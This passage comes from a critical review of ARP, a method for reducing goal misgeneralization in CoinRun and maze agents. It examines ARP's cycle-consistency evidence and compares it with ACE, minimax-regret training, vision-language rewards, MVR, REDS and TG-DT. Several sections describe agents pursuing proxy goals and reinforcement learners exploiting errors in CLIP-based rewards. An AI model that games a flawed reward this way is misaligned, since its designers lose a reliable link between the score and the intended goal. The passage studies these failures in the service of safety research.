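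Kim and colleagues measured the similarity of two trajectories by cycle-consistency. For a step *i* in one trajectory, they found the step *j* in the other with the nearest hidden state, and then the step *k* in the first trajectory nearest to *j*. Step *i* is cycle-consistent if *k* is *i* or an adjacent step. A high percentage of cycle-consistent steps means that the trajectories line up closely. They chose ten CoinRun test levels with different coin positions, collected a successful and a failed trajectory from each, and used the last ten steps.

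| Trajectories compared | Desired result | InstructRL | ARP-DT | ARP-DT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes, different levels | High | 22.66% ± 4.26 | 24.75% ± 1.91 | 29.07% ± 1.39 |
| Two failures, different levels | High | 14.12% ± 2.18 | 24.95% ± 0.46 | 24.29% ± 0.90 |
| Success and failure, same level | Low | 35.09% ± 2.05 | 30.18% ± 1.21 | 5.65% ± 0.25 |

The comparison of success and failure in the same level gives the most direct evidence about the agent's goal. InstructRL's hidden states for the two outcomes overlap considerably, and ARP-DT's overlap only slightly less. ARP-DT+ separates them almost completely, as one would expect if the agent distinguishes reaching the coin from ending up somewhere else. The results for pairs of successes are much weaker. The difference between InstructRL and ARP-DT is smaller than the variation between runs, although Kim and colleagues describe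 ARP as significantly better in all cases.

*Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which shares three authors with ARP, had used the same measure earlier. It trained CoinRun agents on one level and changed only the background in the test. A standard agent succeeded 34.6% of the time and had a cycle-consistency of 18.9%, while an agent trained on randomly distorted images reached 78.1% and 67.8%. ARP's improvement across successful runs is much smaller, although its test levels differed in layout as well as background.

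The figure of 5.65% is also below the minimum that the described method allows. Among all the pairs with one hidden state from each trajectory, one pair must be the closest. Each state in that pair is the other's nearest neighbour, so a cycle that starts there returns to its own step. With ten steps in each trajectory, at least one cycle in ten must therefore return, and cycle-consistency cannot be lower than 10%. Kim and colleagues must have calculated it differently from how they described, perhaps by starting from the last ten steps but searching the whole trajectory for neighbours. The comparison between agents may still be fair if they treated all the agents alike, but the percentages are hard to interpret on their own.

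The separation can also be explained without goals. A successful run ends beside the coin, while a failed one may end at the far wall or in a pit, so the images differ. The returns that ARP receives also differ, because a failed run can last much longer. But the returns cannot be the whole explanation, because ARP-DT also receives them and shows little separation. The analysis partly supports the claim that ARP-DT+ responds differently to reaching the goal, but gives almost no support to the same claim about ARP-DT.

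A better test would check whether the hidden states contain information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues found signs that a standard CoinRun agent's hidden states do not. They trained two controllers to decide when the agent should request help from an expert. The controller that received the game image requested help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that received only the agent's internal features requested help in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and tended to do so near ledges.

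That agent was trained by reinforcement learning and received no instruction, so the finding may not apply to ARP or InstructRL, which both start from a pre-trained image encoder. But researchers could train a small classifier to locate the coin from each policy's hidden states. If the classifier succeeded for ARP-DT+ and failed for InstructRL, it would be easier to attribute ARP's higher scores to the coin itself.

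## How does ARP compare with other remedies and later work?

Researchers have proposed several other remedies for goal misgeneralization. Their published results come from different games, agents and scoring methods, so the scores are little help in judging which remedy works best. Comparing what each one requires is more useful.

| Remedy | What the designer must supply | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
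| More varied training | Training levels where the intended goal and its rivals come apart | The designer overlooks the feature that later changes |
| ACE | Unlabelled images from the new levels and, ideally, one human choice | Neither of its candidate rewards is the intended one |
| Minimax-regret training | A way to generate revealing levels, and a correct reward in them | The search misses those levels or misjudges them |
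| ARP | Expert demonstrations, a written goal and an image-text model | The model does not recognize the goal in the agent's images |

### More varied training

The simplest remedy is to move the coin in some training levels. When Langosco and colleagues did this in just 2% of levels, their agent ran past the coin much less often in the test, and moving it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the training coins at random within the rightmost 20% of the level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Training did not have to cover every coin position the agent would meet, as long as it broke the link between the coin and the far wall.

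How much variation an agent needs depends on the task. In Maze I, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region at the top right and tried larger and larger regions. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In a similar maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, ordinary training failed until about 10% of levels had the cheese away from the corner.

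For an imitation learner, varying the levels also requires varying the demonstrations. In ARP's CoinRun data, 2% would be only ten runs, which would be easy to collect but may be too few. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 levels, 2% of which is about 2,000. Kim and colleagues did not try adding a few such runs to InstructRL's training data, so it is unclear whether ARP beats this simple alternative.

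Shah and colleagues point out that anticipating which features will change is the harder problem. They trained an agent to collect apples, and shields for protection against monsters, in 25-step episodes where monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, but a designer would have to suspect the problem first.

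### Choosing between two candidate goals

Armstrong and colleagues let the agent discover the ambiguity itself. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), works in four steps:

1. The agent learns from the training levels which situations bring a reward.
2. It explores 50 of the new levels, moving mainly to the right, and saves images from the first 50 steps. It receives no reward there.
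3. ACE compares these images with the training situations and forms two candidate rewards. In CoinRun, one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looks at a typical image for each candidate and picks the intended one. The agent then trains for 100,000 steps in the new levels with that candidate as its reward.

The resulting agent collected 71.70% of randomly placed coins, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that maximized the average of the two candidates, without the human choice, collected 65.42%. Where the standard agent got stuck at the right-hand wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. ARP-DT+ had a similar score of 72.36%, but its set-up was too different for a comparison.

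ACE had extra practice in the new levels and the standard agent had none, so some of the gain could come from skill. Armstrong also works for a company, Aligned AI, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how it arrives at its candidates.

Both ACE and ARP rely on a person to specify the goal. ARP's user writes a sentence in advance and needs no images from the new levels, but has to guess which details matter. ACE's user sees the competing interpretations before choosing. In Maze II, ARP's instruction happened to include the word "line", which identified the intended goal. An instruction to collect "the yellow object" would have fitted the training levels equally well but sent the agent to the gem.

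### Minimax regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues train the agent on the levels where its mistakes cost most. They measure the cost by regret, the gap between the best return that any policy could expect in a level θ and the return that the agent's policy π can expect:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

A second program, the adversary, selects levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to do better in them. If the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is somewhere else. The adversary then selects more of those levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

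They prove two theorems about why this should help. The first concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels and in practice stops slightly short of the best possible average. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training stops within 0.02 of the best. If pursuing the wrong goal lowers the return in only 1% of levels, a policy that always pursues it loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop at this policy. The same policy can do badly in a new environment where pursuing the wrong goal lowers the return in most levels.

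The second theorem shows that if a policy's worst-case regret is within some margin of the lowest achievable, its expected return is within the same margin of the best possible for any new mix of the same levels. This is because the policy in the basic setting can see which level it is in, so an ideal policy has no regret in any level. A policy within 0.02 of that ideal has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level, and therefore also on average for any mix of them.

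The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can select, and it assumes the reward is correct in all of them. ARP's setting meets neither condition, because the agent learns from recordings that contain no reward and no moved coins. When no available level exposes the wrong goal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as Trinh and colleagues' method, in which the agent asks an expert for help.

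In practice, the results fall short of the theorem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three gridworlds and varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The best regret-based method, ACCEL, creates variations of difficult levels. It avoided the wrong goal at every share they tested when it had exact regret values. But a separate program had to solve each maze to calculate those values. Without such a program, the adversary has to estimate the best possible return from the highest return the agent has achieved in that level.

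That estimate failed in Keys and Chests, where the agent collects keys to open chests and earns a reward for each chest. The revealing levels have few chests, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by chance, and the estimate of its regret is too low. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in this game. When the training mix contained no revealing levels, ACCEL prevented the failure only if its edits could create some.

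ARP's CoinRun demonstrations are of this last kind, and ARP handles them by using what CLIP has learned about how coins look. This makes ARP easier to set up than the other remedies, but it depends on CLIP recognizing the goal in the agent's images. A designer could also combine the approaches, for example by giving ARP a few demonstrations in which the coin has been moved.

### Imitating experts or maximizing the score

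Other researchers have used image-text similarity as a reward for agents that learn by trial and error. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents at Google DeepMind to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. They did not use the raw similarity *s*(*o*, *l*) between an image *o* and a goal *l*. They compared it with the similarity of the same image to other possible goals *l*′:

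$$p(o,l)=\frac{\exp(s(o,l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(s(o,l')/\tau)}$$

Here τ controls how sharply the formula favours the best match. When *p* exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

ARP uses the same kind of similarity for a different purpose. A reinforcement learner keeps whatever raises its reward, so if CLIP gives a high score to a view that only resembles the goal, the learner can learn to seek out that view. ARP's policy learns to copy the expert's actions, with the score as an additional input, so nothing in training rewards it for finding images that CLIP scores too highly. This is a safety advantage, but it limits ARP to behaviour that an expert has already demonstrated, whereas Baumli and colleagues needed no demonstrations.

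Errors in the score can still mislead ARP even if the agent doesn't exploit them, because a wrong score changes the target return, which may change the next action.

It is uncertain how much agents exploit errors in the reward in practice. Baumli and colleagues found a systematic gap between CLIP's reward and the true one, but the two rose together. In their training runs, they saw no case where the true reward fell while CLIP's kept rising, though longer training could change that. Larger image-text models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards and better agents.

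Two of their findings suggest easy improvements to ARP. Descriptions such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than commands such as "Open [TASK]", probably because CLIP was trained on captions, which describe pictures. ARP's instructions are closer to commands ("Navigate a maze to collect the yellow cheese."), and Kim and colleagues did not compare different wordings of the same goal. ARP also uses the raw similarity, which can vary with the overall look of a level. Comparing each image with several alternative goals would cancel out some of that variation.

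### Limits that Kim and colleagues state

Besides the reliance on single images, Kim and colleagues name the simplicity of their tasks as a limitation, since each has only one condition for success. They suggest combining ARP with large language models for more complex problems. They did not include Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues had also used, though it would have been a natural next step. In that environment, agents trained where keys were scarce went on to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, even when they had far more keys than they needed.

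In their impact statement, the researchers expect no significant harm to society because ARP works only in simulation so far. They foresee privacy problems if others apply it in the real world, because imitation requires large amounts of data. They also warn that an imitator may copy harmful actions in its demonstrations, such as violence towards pedestrians. They call for future agents with "safe adaptation" as well as better performance.

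The statement does not discuss goal misgeneralization, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues do in theirs. They note that a technique could make outcomes worse if it makes agents more capable in new situations without correcting their goals. This applies to ARP if part of its improvement comes from better skills.

### What later work changed

*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) addresses the single-image limit, which it explains using the example of a humanoid robot learning to run. Running requires the legs to alternate, but an agent that maximizes image-text similarity learns to hold or repeat whichever pose looks most like running. MVR scores whole videos from four camera angles against the text. It then learns which of the robot's states tend to occur in high-scoring videos and rewards the robot for reaching them.

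MVR outperformed two earlier methods based on image-text and video-text similarity across 19 simulated tasks. It adds its score to an ordinary task reward. Luo and colleagues say the added term vanishes once the robot moves like the best videos so far, but by their formula, the incentive to raise the score is still half as strong at that point as it is for a robot far below that standard. MVR also needs a task reward, which ARP was designed to do without.

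Changyeon Kim and Kimin Lee, who both worked on ARP, addressed the single-image and single-condition limits in a later paper, *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025). Its method, REDS, divides a task into steps and gives each step its own text instruction. From a short sequence of images, REDS infers which step the robot is on and calculates a reward for that step. In a test where a real robot had to attach a table leg, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.10 to 2.45 after 150 episodes of practice with REDS. With two other reward methods, the average rose by 0.15 or less.

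In REDS, Kim, Heo and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on expert data is prone to errors, so they also collect imperfect attempts and train the model on those. ARP-DT+ fine-tunes CLIP on expert demonstrations alone, so adding a few failed runs might improve its reward, particularly runs that reach the wall without the coin. But REDS lacks ARP's main protection, because its robot learns by maximizing the reward. It also needs someone to define the steps, and it still has trouble detecting subtle changes such as a screw turning.

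A third line of work returns to fixed text. In *Decision Transformers As Zero-Shot Learners via Text-Behavior Alignment*, Zhang, Martinez and colleagues (2026) train a decision transformer on many tasks, each with written descriptions. Their method, TG-DT, places descriptions and recorded behaviour in one shared space, as CLIP does with images and captions. On ML45, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, TG-DT earned an average return of 309.6 on new tasks from text alone, compared with 157.4 and 163.2 for two language-conditioned imitation-learning methods. The best method overall earned 311.8, but it had to interact with the new task first.

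TG-DT's description stays the same throughout an episode, as InstructRL's does. Training on different tasks encourages the policy to use the description, but CoinRun's single instruction would not. Zhang and colleagues also rely on templated descriptions that include details such as the expected return, and they leave free-form instructions to future work. *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is in the same line of work, and none of its six baselines scores images against text as ARP does.

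None of these projects tests whether an agent pursues the wrong goal when the intended one moves. A limited search of arXiv found no later paper that reproduces ARP or tests the claim that it reduces goal misgeneralization. In their short review of remedies, Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal by Starace to steer reinforcement learners with written task descriptions, but they don't mention ARP.
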